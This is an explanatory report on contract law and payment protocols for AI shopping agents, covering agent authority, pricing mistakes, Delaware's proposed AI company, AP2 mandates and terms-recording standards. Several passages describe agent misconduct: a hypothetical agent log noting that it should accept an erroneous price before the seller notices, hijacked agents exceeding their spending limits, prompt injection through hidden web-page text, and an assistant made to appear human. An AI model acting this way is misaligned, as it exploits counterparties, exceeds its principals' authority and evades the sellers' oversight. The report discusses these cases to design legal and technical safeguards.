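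If the agent is only a tool, its authority doesn't matter, and the order it placed is the retailer's. This is harsher on the retailer when it has never dealt with the supplier before and has done nothing to suggest that large orders were acceptable. In most cases, though, the same evidence matters under both approaches. If the supplier saw the mandate before accepting, it could not reasonably believe that the agent had power to spend $90,000, and it would also struggle to rely on an order it knew the retailer did not expect.

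The retailer could also become bound after the purchase. If it learns what the agent did, keeps all 3,600 sensors and starts selling them, a court could hold that it has ratified the purchase, which means approving an unauthorised act afterwards. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog and podcast, lists ratification among the ways companies could become bound by contracts their agents negotiate.

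### Terms that no human read

The terms the retailer accepted are harder to determine. Section 14 of UETA allows a contract to form without human review but leaves its terms to other law. For online terms, American courts usually ask whether the website gave reasonably clear notice of them and whether the customer showed agreement, for instance by clicking a button. An agent can read 40 pages of terms in seconds, so it has better notice than most human customers, but nobody at the retailer has received any notice. The law generally treats what a human employee learns on the job as the employer's knowledge, but it has no equivalent rule for a tool.

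The supplier can reasonably reply that people who sign a document without reading it are generally bound, and that a company that sends software to sign has made much the same choice. The retailer's best defence is the ordinary rule against surprise terms. Under the American Law Institute's contract restatement, a standard term is not part of the contract if the party that wrote it had reason to believe the other side would have refused the deal had it known about the term. A clause letting the supplier replace the sensors with a cheaper model might fail that test, while a 30-day deadline for complaints probably would not. Both arguments work only if the parties can prove which terms were on the page when the agent accepted.

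### The $0.25 sensors

These rules are harder to apply when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose the supplier's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers the sensors at $0.25 each. The retailer's agent accepts at once. The retailer claims 2,000 sensors for $500 instead of $50,000, and the supplier refuses to ship them.

Section 10 of UETA gives the supplier little help. It lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 2,000 instead of 200 on a website that offered no chance to correct it, but in this case no individual typed anything. Section 10 leaves other errors to the ordinary law of mistake.

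The law of mistake is fairly generous to the supplier. Under the restatement, a party can cancel a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the exchange materially worse for it, and was not a risk that it should bear. It must also show either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcement would be unconscionable. A retailer whose approved suppliers all charge around $25 would struggle to deny that it had reason to know. Its better argument is that the supplier should bear the risk of a wrong price because it chose to let software set prices without a check, presumably to save time and money.

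Under Article 8 of the model law, which UNCITRAL made optional, the retailer cannot rely on the $0.25 offer if the supplier could not reasonably have expected it and the retailer knew, or should have known, that the supplier did not expect it. The article also covers programming errors and interference by third parties, so it could apply to an agent manipulated by a hidden instruction on a web page.

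The test is what the supplier could have expected, so the supplier's own records matter. If its log shows that the agent had made the same decimal error four times that month, the supplier could reasonably have expected it to happen again.

### Whose knowledge counts

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is the leading case on mistakes in contracts between algorithms. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had largely written. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut off part of its system from outside market prices, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. The platform then automatically sold the holdings of traders who had borrowed to invest. B2C2's program, which lacked market data, offered the best available price, its default of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the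 going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that the other side was mistaken, but no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The programs were deterministic, meaning that they always gave the same output for the same input, so the majority of the court treated B2C2's knowledge as whatever the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time of writing the program until the trades took place. Boonen had not set the price in the belief that only a mistaken trader would accept it, or in order to exploit such a trader. The majority also held that the mistake was about how the platform would work, not about a term of the trades. The court found Quoine liable for breach of contract.

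Jonathan Mance, a British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Any such trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The same court had reached a different result in 2005, in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*. A website had mistakenly advertised laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them overnight and received automatic confirmations. The court held the contracts void because the buyers knew of the error, which their online messages to each other that night helped prove.

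The rules would treat the $0.25 sensors differently:

| Rule | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US law of mistake | Whether the retailer had reason to know, and who should bear the risk | The supplier escapes |
| *Quoine* majority | What the people behind the retailer's agent knew or foresaw | The sale may stand, unless they set the agent up to exploit errors |
| Mance's dissent | What an honest trader would have thought on learning of the sale | The supplier escapes |
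| Model law, article 8 | What the supplier could have expected, and what the retailer should have known | The supplier escapes, if the state has enacted the article |

It is unclear how far the majority's approach in *Quoine* extends to today's AI agents, because they are not deterministic. Nobody at the retailer may have considered what its agent should do with an absurd price, but the agent might still write in its log that the price looks like an error and that it should accept before the seller notices. If the agent is merely a tool, the log is output that no human read, so its contents are not obviously the retailer's knowledge. The log looks very much like the messages that defeated the printer buyers' claim, and it would be the most revealing document in the case, but a court that followed *Quoine* closely would have to ignore it.

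### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies are also responsible for what their software tells people. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but the airline refused.

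In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had given a customer false information. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and is harmed by. It described the airline's defence as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that claim and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot.

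The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that both defendants portrayed the software as more than a tool, but for opposite reasons. Quoine wanted the algorithm's knowledge attributed to the algorithm's user, and Air Canada wanted to avoid responsibility for the chatbot's statements, but neither argument succeeded.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and it concerned a human customer. Under the same reasoning, the supplier would be responsible if its agent falsely told the retailer's agent that the sensors were waterproof. But the retailer would have to show that it relied on the statement, even though only its software had read it. The easiest proof would be a record of its agent rejecting other sensors because they weren't waterproof.

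### When the buyer is a consumer

Consumer law adds protections that two companies do not have, but most of them assume that the consumer personally makes the purchase. UETA's right to undo a mistake, which the parties cannot waive by contract, covers errors made by an individual. A consumer whose agent orders 200 rolls of paper towels instead of 20 has not personally made one. Under E-SIGN, a business that must give a consumer information in writing can send it electronically only after the consumer has consented in a way that shows they can open it. It is unclear whether an agent can give that consent for the consumer.

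Payment rules have a similar gap. US law limits a consumer's losses from an unauthorised bank transfer, in some cases to $50, if they report it promptly. A transfer counts as unauthorised only if another person made it without actual authority. If an agent is just the consumer's tool, the consumer made the payment, even if it was a mistake. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks "Pay"* points out that some users already have agents complete entire purchases with stored payment details and may never see the website, though many systems still ask for confirmation or have preset limits.

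It may also be hard to tell whose agent a system is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that many AI companies offer shopping inside their own platforms through partnerships with established retailers. A consumer who asks such an assistant for running shoes may be using a system that the shop's business partner designed and controls.

In the European Union, consumers can cancel most distance purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so their right to cancel doesn't depend on whether they or their agent made a mistake.

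### Can courts manage with existing law?

McCormack and Hoffman, whose paper AAA-ICDR published, told Consumer Finance Monitor that contract law relies on assent, notice, disclosure, authorisation and intent, all of which are harder to apply when the buyer or seller is autonomous software. They expect new kinds of litigation, including class actions over errors that agents repeat thousands or even millions of times. The trade news site Forkast reports their view that market forces alone will not solve these problems. The history of electronic bills of lading gives that view some support, since the company that pays for a good record is often not the one that needs it.

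UNCITRAL, by contrast, drafted the model law on the assumption that existing law can deal with unexpected outputs. It also heard concerns that a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with domestic contract law, so it made article 8 optional. Riedl and Desai (2025) also argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that the law has robust ways of ensuring that an agent does what its principal wants and no more. But some of those ways work only on humans, such as the threat of a lawsuit or a ruined career that deters a broker from exceeding instructions.

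The ordinary sensor order supports the second camp. At $25 a sensor, statutes more than 20 years old bind the retailer to the contract. At $0.25, most existing rules release the supplier. A price of $17.50 would be harder to judge because it could be an error or a sale, but it would be just as hard if two humans had agreed on it.

McCormack and Hoffman's argument is stronger when the same error is repeated in many contracts. Suppose the supplier's agent makes the $0.25 offer to 400 buyers before anyone notices, and each orders 2,000 sensors. The supplier stands to lose $19.8 million. If a court asks what any reasonable buyer would have known, one ruling may settle most of the cases. If it asks what the people behind each buyer's agent knew, as in *Quoine*, it may need evidence from all 400 companies. The choice of test could therefore determine whether the supplier can afford to litigate.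 If some buyers are in Singapore and others in Texas, both tests may apply to the same mistake.

Hoffman observes that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technologies one case at a time. This works reasonably well when disputes arrive slowly, but early litigants bear the expense of settling the law, and companies deploying agents now have to guess how courts will rule.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

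Delaware, where more than 60% of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, is considering a more radical solution. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), a separate legal entity with a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. The AIC, not the software, would be the party to contracts and could sue and be sued. The draft would also make the AI agent a legal agent of the company, which it cannot be under the tool theory.

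AICs would exist only in supervised trials of up to 24 months each, and could deal only with other entities, not consumers. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its owner, registration number, liability protections and the trial's end date. Its manager would have to keep a signed record of every action.

Two of the bill's provisions address questions that *Quoine* left open. An AIC is presumed to know any fact that its AI agent possesses or can derive from its abilities and training, and the agent is presumed to intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. If the retailer bought the $0.25 sensors through an AIC whose agent had just compared several offers near $25, the AIC would be presumed to know the market price and would struggle to deny that it had reason to suspect an error.

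The bill's supporters argue that it would give injured parties someone to hold responsible. In Fortune (2026), Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the chief executive of the legal AI company Norm Ai, wrote that a legal entity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Both have an interest in the outcome. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework, and Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring in about a third of the state's revenue.

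The argument also understates present law, which gives the supplier a defined party to claim against, the retailer. If the retailer moved its purchasing agent into an AIC, the supplier could generally claim only against the AIC, as long as the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the order. To meet that standard, it would need enough cash and more assets than debts, with the minimum set by the secretary of state. The owner would remain liable if it used the AIC for fraud or knowingly let it operate outside its stated purpose.

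Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, objects to Delaware's plan, asking why anyone would want an entity that protects the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. He also cites the law professor Ann Lipton, who doubts that the liability protection would work. The protection would have limits under the draft, because other law could still make an owner liable for its own conduct, such as carelessly configuring the agent. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 requesting documents about the plan. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) identifies transparency as a major open question. Under the draft, the records that participants submit to the supervisors would not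 be public.

The proposal was still not law in late November 2026. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware in the summer that the legislature would not consider it until 2027.

An AIC would in some ways be safer to deal with than an ordinary limited liability company. The retailer could already put its agent in a subsidiary with almost no money, and Delaware would require no minimum capital. But a supplier would struggle to check an AIC's finances before accepting an order. The certificate that creates the company may contain only a few items, such as its name, owner and purpose, which do not include its capital. To reach the retailer's own assets, the supplier would have to prove how much money the AIC had when its agent placed the order, using records that the AIC itself keeps.

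## Proving who the agent acts for and what it may do

To hold the retailer to the sensor order, the supplier has to prove the agent's identity, meaning that the key that signed the order belongs to an agent that runs for the retailer, and its authority, meaning that the retailer allowed it to place the order. Either proof can fail while the other holds. Someone using a stolen key, for example, can pass the identity check without having any authority. A mandate can also be genuine but come from someone with no power to sign for the retailer.

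### Tying a key to a company

A public key is only a number, so someone has to confirm whose it is. The usual method is a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a named company. A certificate authority looks the company up in the official register, checks that the applicant may act for it, and signs the certificate. The retailer can then use its own key to sign a statement naming its agent's key. The supplier then checks the authority's signature on the retailer's certificate, the retailer's signature on the statement naming the agent's key, and the agent's signature on the order.

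The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, offers two ways of vouching for a key. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls the first the user credential model. An outside issuer, such as the user's bank, gives the user a digital credential that has its own key, and vouches that the key signs only after the user has consented. One credential can authorise many agents. In the second model, the company that supplies the agent vouches for the user's consent and signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but every shop and bank must decide whether to trust each agent provider.

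Neither model fully shows the supplier that the buyer may commit the retailer, because AP2 defines the user as a human. The sample credential in its documentation shows the last four digits of a payment card, the card network and an identifier. This would tell the supplier that the cardholder approved the mandate, but not that the cardholder is a purchasing manager who may commit the retailer to $50,000. The European Union's digital identity wallets may provide this evidence, since they can hold proof of a person's power to represent a company. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the European project WE BUILD and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, see the wallets as a foundation for trust in agents.

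### Stolen keys and withdrawn permission

The damage a thief can do depends on which key they steal. A thief with the agent's key and a copy of its mandate can place orders only on the mandate's terms, so a list of approved suppliers and an early expiry both limit the damage. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour. A thief with the retailer's own key can write new mandates with any limit. Losing an agent provider's key is worst because the thief can sign mandates for all the provider's customers, and AP2 requires providers to keep this key where the agent cannot reach it.

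An owner who discovers that a key has been stolen asks the certificate authority to revoke its certificate, and the authority publishes the revocation. Signatures made with the stolen key still pass the mathematical check, so the supplier learns of the theft only if it looks up the key's status. Suppose the retailer reports the theft at 10:00, and at 10:20 the supplier receives an order dated 9:50. The order may have been delayed or backdated, and only an outside record of when it was signed can show which.

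A principal may also withdraw an agent's permission when no key has been lost. AP2 advises agent developers to let users manage their active mandates. But the checks it lists for shops and payment companies do not include whether the user has withdrawn the mandate, although the underlying credential format has an optional field for this.

The law already puts much of this risk on the customer rather than the bank. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from Goodwin, an American law firm that advises payment companies, a user who hands payment credentials to an AI agent is responsible for what follows unless the bank had notice of a revocation or breached its own security procedures. For a commercial transfer such as the retailer's $50,000, the bank and customer may agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment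 generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The retailer therefore needs proof of when it told the bank to stop.

### How AP2 mandates work

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and places the order, and the merchant sells them. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's means of payment. The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the merchant. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate.

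AP2 bars language models from running the trusted surface, the screen where the user gives approval, and requires ordinary code to perform every check in the protocol. Its specification describes preventing prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model, as infeasible, so the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 also allows one company to fill several or all of the roles, but a firm that supplies the agent, the approval screen and the wallet would largely be vouching for itself.

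There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers how much the agent pays, to whom and by what means, and goes to the payment companies. Each can be open, setting limits for a purchase nobody has chosen yet, or closed, authorising one particular purchase.

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that lists the approved suppliers, and an open payment mandate with the $60,000 limit. Both expire after 24 hours and contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the matching secret key.
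2. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the retailer's purchasing manager, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. The surface then signs them.
3. The agent negotiates with the supplier, which signs the resulting checkout: 2,000 sensors for $50,000, with its delivery and returns policies.
4. The agent writes and signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the hash of the supplier's signed checkout.
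5. The credential provider checks the closed payment mandate against the open one and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The supplier checks that the hash matches its own checkout and that the order respects the open checkout mandate. Its processor checks the payment mandate and takes the money.
7. The supplier signs a checkout receipt and the processor signs a payment receipt. Each receipt states whether the step succeeded and contains the hash of the closed mandate it answers.

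The split limits what each company learns. The credential provider sees the hash of the checkout but not the sensors, and the agent can show the supplier its entry on the approved list without revealing its competitors' names.

A hijacked agent might try to avoid all this by using an ordinary checkout with no mandate. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) that AP2 works alongside, prevents this by requiring the shop to refuse any purchase without a checkout mandate once both sides have switched on the AP2 extension.

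### Approving the basket or signing limits

AP2 calls the steps above the "human not present" mode. When the user is present, they see the final basket and sign the closed mandates directly, without any open ones. A dispute over such a purchase is fairly simple, because the signature covers these sensors at this price. This mode is close to an ordinary online checkout, and AP2's designers note that an ordinary checkout can often replace it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, also requires the user to approve every purchase.

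When limits are signed in advance, the record proves that the manager approved them and that the agent's key signed the choice of basket. An arbitrator can recalculate years later whether the basket fits the limits. The agent must tell the user what it thinks it should buy, and the user approves that version. If a merchant is unsure whether an order meets the user's conditions, it can return an error that requires the user to approve the purchase in person.

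In a dispute, AP2 requires the verifier to recompute the hash of the supplier's checkout and repeat the supplier's original checks on the checkout mandate. The verifier then checks that the payment mandate refers to the same checkout and that each receipt contains the hash of its closed mandate. If the supplier has since changed the price in its file, the first step fails.

If every check passes, the record shows what the user and each company saw. It does not show that working sensors arrived, since neither receipt covers delivery. AP2 also does not specify how long the parties must keep the mandates or how to retrieve them. Only the shopping agent and the merchant may hold the checkout mandate, so if both have deleted it, the payment companies have only its hash.

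### A second order for $25,000

The $50,000 order passes every check. Suppose that an hour later the agent orders $25,000 of sensors from another approved supplier under the same mandate. The two orders total $75,000, but the retailer meant $60,000 to be the limit for the whole day. Whether the second order is blocked depends on how the retailer expressed that limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* offers an "amount range", which applies to each payment separately, and a "budget", which applies to the total.

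| Rule | Effect on the second order | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range, up to $60,000 | Passes, since $25,000 is under the limit | The payment companies, one order at a time |
| Budget, $60,000 in total | Fails, since $50,000 + $25,000 = $75,000 | A payment company that keeps a running total |
| No reuse of a mandate without a rejection receipt | The agent should never send the order | The retailer's own agent |

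If the retailer uses only an amount range, the no-reuse rule should stop the second order. The first order succeeded, so the agent holds no rejection and must not present the mandate again. But the rule works only if the agent follows it. AP2 lists this danger under "double spend" and attributes it to a hijacked or malicious shopping agent, yet the only safeguards it requires are the agent's responsibility. Payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

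The rule is stronger if ordinary code enforces it. AP2 suggests putting the agent's key behind a program that checks each closed mandate before signing it, and requires that the language model be unable to tamper with the receipts. The retailer then relies on whoever operates that program. The second supplier cannot inspect the program and sees only a valid mandate for an order well under $60,000. The supplier would have a good claim that the retailer must pay, since the law generally treats the agent's order as the retailer's own.

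The budget moves the decision to a verifier, but AP2 does not specify which company should keep the total. A credential provider can count only the payments it handles. If the agent paid for the first order through one wallet and the second through another, each wallet's total would be below $60,000. The retailer can prevent this by limiting the mandate to a single means of payment. Some software may not keep a total at all. Farigate, a small vendor of software that verifies AP2 mandates, stated in its documentation that it recorded budget limits as evidence but did not yet enforce them across orders.

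Version 0.2 also leaves the budget's unit unclear. The documentation defines amount limits in cents, but its example maximum is 100.50, which can only be dollars. It gives no unit for the budget, whose example is 1000.00. If the retailer writes 6,000,000, meaning cents, and the verifier reads dollars, the limit becomes $6 million instead of $60,000.

Naming the goods would also help. An open checkout mandate can specify items and quantities, and the supplier must check that the order matches them exactly. If the retailer had specified 2,000 sensors, an order for 1,000 more would fail the supplier's check, but a duplicate order for 2,000 would pass.

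### What the Visa and Mastercard schemes sign

The card networks have their own schemes, which differ in what is signed. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its web request to a shop. The signature covers the shop's address, the page, the time and whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop, or the security service in front of its website, checks the signature against a public key from a directory of agents that Visa has approved. The signature proves the agent's identity, but any information about what the customer wants is the agent's own statement.

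Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is mainly about an agent's authority. The card issuer signs a credential linking the cardholder to a key. The cardholder uses that key to sign limits and name the agent's key, and the agent signs the final purchase. The FIDO Alliance reports that Mastercard developed the framework with Google and designed it to work with AP2. Both companies have contributed their specifications to the alliance, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group.

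| Scheme | Who signs | What the signatures cover | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent | The agent's request to one shop | The shop or its security service |
| Verifiable Intent | The card issuer, the cardholder and the agent | The cardholder's key, the limits and the purchase | The merchant and the card network |
| AP2 | The user or agent provider, the agent, the merchant and the processor | The limits, the basket, the payment and the receipts | The merchant and the payment companies |

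A shop could use the schemes together, checking Visa's signature to decide whether to let an agent in and a mandate to decide whether to accept its order. Visa relies on rules as well as signatures. According to Goodwin, the rules require companies that provide agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, apply controls that match it and keep the records.

### Amazon v Perplexity

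All of this assumes that the agent identifies itself, and an agent that shops through its user's own account may not do so. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued, complaining that Comet made the assistant look like a person using an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from the site.

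The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban on 4 August. The judges thought Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). On their reasoning, it is the user who accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost reported.

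Rijo concludes that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic, but the ruling is narrower. The appeal was about a temporary order, and the court considered only whether Amazon was likely to succeed under hacking laws. It did not decide who is bound by a purchase that Comet makes, or whether Amazon could enforce a contract term against its customers' agents.

Still, the ruling weakens a shop's power to make agents identify themselves. A signature such as Visa's can prove that a visitor is a known agent, but a visitor without one isn't necessarily human, and an agent has a reason to stay hidden if the shop might block it. Suppose a customer tells Amazon they never placed an order. Amazon's records show a login to the right account from the customer's own browser, and they could look the same whether the customer or the assistant clicked the button. If the assistant did, Amazon has no mandate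 to show what the customer allowed it to buy.

### Permission to spend and what the buyer wanted

Even a complete set of mandates may not prove that the purchase was what the buyer wanted. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with $5,000 to book a family vacation. It buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an airline's counteroffer that drops the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, calls AP2's signed mandates necessary but insufficient, because permission to spend does not give the agent permission to make judgements for the user.

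AP2 is designed on the assumption that a model may choose badly or be misled by a malicious product listing, so the checks on the closed mandate stop the loss from exceeding the limits the user signed. This protects users, but only modestly when a family loses the whole $5,000 within those limits.

Wagman proposes that mandates include the user's priorities and conditions, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 could accommodate that rule, because anyone can define a new type of constraint. However, a verifier must treat a constraint it doesn't recognise as failed, so users with unusual conditions will have to approve purchases themselves until most shops support those conditions. Nor can anyone anticipate every condition. Goodwin gives the example of a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could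 argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Asking the user to review the terms of each purchase would reduce the risk, but Goodwin notes that it would also make the product less attractive.

Another weakness of the mandate as evidence of intent is that the agent drafts it. If the user asks for the second weekend in July and the agent writes down the third, the user's signed approval makes the wrong date look deliberate. The user's original request would reveal the error, but AP2 does not make it part of the record. Goodwin expects disputes between users and agent providers to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

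Banks usually see less than the mandate contains. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a banking conference in November 2026 discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give card companies and merchants access to what the consumer authorised, information they do not routinely exchange today. Under AP2 the payment companies would see the limits, the payee and the amount, but would still see the goods only as a hash, so a bank could tell that the agent stayed under $5,000 but not that it booked the wrong weekend.

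The means of payment therefore affects who bears the loss. According to Goodwin, American law presumes that consumers who gave an agent their bank account credentials authorised its debits, even those that went beyond their instructions, but credit card customers can dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The merchant usually bears the cost of a successful dispute, even if it sold exactly what the agent ordered. A New York enforcement attorney on the November panel said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

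Wagman doubts that the companies writing the protocols will settle who bears the loss, since each would prefer it to fall on someone else. As a precedent, Wagman points to chip cards, where the card industry gave everyone a strong reason to upgrade by making whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain counterfeit losses. A similar rule for agents could put the loss on whichever company failed to obtain or check a mandate. It would not help the family with the wrong weekend, because their mandate was valid.

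## Recording which terms were agreed

Suppose the 2,000 sensors arrive and 300 are faulty. The retailer's bank statement shows that it paid the supplier $50,000, and the mandate shows that its purchasing manager allowed the agent to spend that much. Neither shows whether the retailer can get a refund, which country's law governs the sale or where it would have to bring a claim. Those rules are in the supplier's terms, which are often on a web page that the supplier can edit at any time.

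People who make a deal usually leave a record of its terms without trying to. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* lists messages, drafts, a signed copy and somebody who remembers what the parties meant. Two agents may leave only a record of payment. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, imagines an agent that buys a dataset from a supplier in India and finds that half of it is corrupted. The buyer can prove it paid, but it's unclear whether the supplier has since changed the terms or whether Indian or Korean law applies.

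AP2's hash of the checkout solves this only if the checkout contains the terms themselves. If it contains a link to them, the hash covers only the link, and the supplier can rewrite the linked page without any check failing.

### The Ricardian contract

Ian Grigg's 2004 paper *The Ricardian Contract* describes a solution that he and Gary Howland had used since 1996 in a payment system called Ricardo. They wanted to trade bonds online and needed to identify what each payment was a payment of. Earlier systems used numbers. The first eCash currency with real value, issued by an American bank, was reportedly number 4 because the test currencies had taken 0 to 3. But a bondholder can't learn from a number what happens if another company takes over the issuer. Grigg reasoned that a bond is a contract, so the system should identify it by its contract.

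A Ricardian contract is a text file in ordinary legal language, with a few labelled fields that a program can read, such as the issuer's name and the number of decimal places. The issuer signs the file and includes the public key needed to check the signature. Anyone can compute the file's hash, and the system puts that hash in every payment, receipt and balance.

This prevents what Grigg calls "frog-boiling", in which the stronger party changes a contract little by little. If the issuer rewrites the file, the new version has a new hash, while the customers' signed records still contain the old one. Customers' software also needs to keep the file, because a payment of 1,000 units of "972097bb" means nothing without it. Grigg did not know how much weight a court would give to the presumption that customers have the contract, or when it would find that they had accepted it.

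Grigg reports that the form had supported about 20 financial instruments by 2004, and that the parties settled claims "without undue fuss" by referring to the document. His example is a dispute that went to a court in Anguilla in 2001 and then to the American Arbitration Association. This is weak evidence because one of the parties was Grigg's own company and he calls the account anecdotal. He used the hash function SHA-1, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a modern version needs a stronger function such as SHA-256.

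### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that moves money when set conditions are met. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, coined the term in 1994. *On the intersection of Ricardian and Smart Contracts* (Grigg, 2015) uses crowdfunding to show how smart contracts differ from Ricardian contracts. The crowdfunding program collects contributions until a deadline, then pays the project if the total has reached the target and refunds contributors if it hasn't. The program contains no description of the project or of what contributors can do if it never delivers. Linking to a web page doesn't help much, because the page can change or disappear.

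Smart contracts and Ricardian contracts can work together. For the sensors, a smart contract could hold the $50,000 until the warehouse confirms delivery, while a Ricardian contract defines what counts as a working sensor and states who pays for returns. Grigg points out that the contract in the legal sense is the agreement between the parties, not either of these records. A court decides what the parties agreed from all the evidence, and a document is only the best attempt at recording it.

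Fisher and McCormack (2026) say in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that the name "smart contract" has misled people. An agreement can include warranties and remedies that matter long after payment, and applying them requires judging what is reasonable, which a fixed program cannot do. Szabo's original design included arbitrators for this reason.

### The Legal Context Protocol

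Fisher runs Integra Ledger, a company that uses blockchains to protect legal documents. On 24 June 2026, Integra and McCormack's American Arbitration Association launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), a free open standard whose founding contributors include Google, IBM and the digital-dollar company Circle. LCP applies much of Grigg's idea to anything an agent might buy. The parties choose their own terms, and LCP standardises how an agent finds those terms and how either side identifies them later.

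A seller adopts the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) by putting a file named legal-context.json in a fixed folder on its website, so an agent that knows the seller's web address can find it. *The Standard*, the binding core of the LCP specification, requires only one field in that file, the address of the terms. The terms must be a separate downloadable file, such as a PDF or plain text, not a section of a web page. Everything else is optional, and the specification groups the options into four levels.

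| Level | What the seller publishes | What the record can show | Example in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | A link to the terms | Where the seller kept its terms | One cheap request for data |
| 2. Provable | The hash of the terms | Exactly which document applied | A recurring subscription |
| 3. Signed | A demand that the buyer sign | That the buyer's key accepted that document | A $25,000 annual commitment |
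| 4. Integrated | A dispute process, jurisdiction, returns service and contacts | Where the buyer can take a complaint | A purchase that needs outside arbitration |

The examples come from *Appendix A* of the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), which follows one corporate buyer through all four levels. The buyer's policy lets its agent sign alone only for commitments under $10,000, so a human approves the $25,000 commitment. That pause comes from the buyer's policy, although PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes the standard itself as halting higher-risk choices until a person approves them. The American Arbitration Association states that LCP does not slow or block a deal.

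At level 4, the seller can also publish a hash of its arbitration clause so an arbitrator can confirm the wording. The hash of the terms does not cover the file that names the dispute process and jurisdiction, so a careful seller would repeat those details in the terms document.

### Tying the terms to the payment

The hash of the terms is most useful when the agent receives it before paying. Under x402, a seller answers an agent's request with a price, and the Legal Context Protocol's *x402 Integration* adds the hash to that answer. The agent downloads the terms and computes their hash. If the two hashes match, it saves the file and pays, and the seller's confirmation contains the same hash. Agent Legal Context's *Transaction-Time Verification*, an earlier draft of the standard, advises agents to check just before paying because the seller may have changed its terms since the agent first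 read them.

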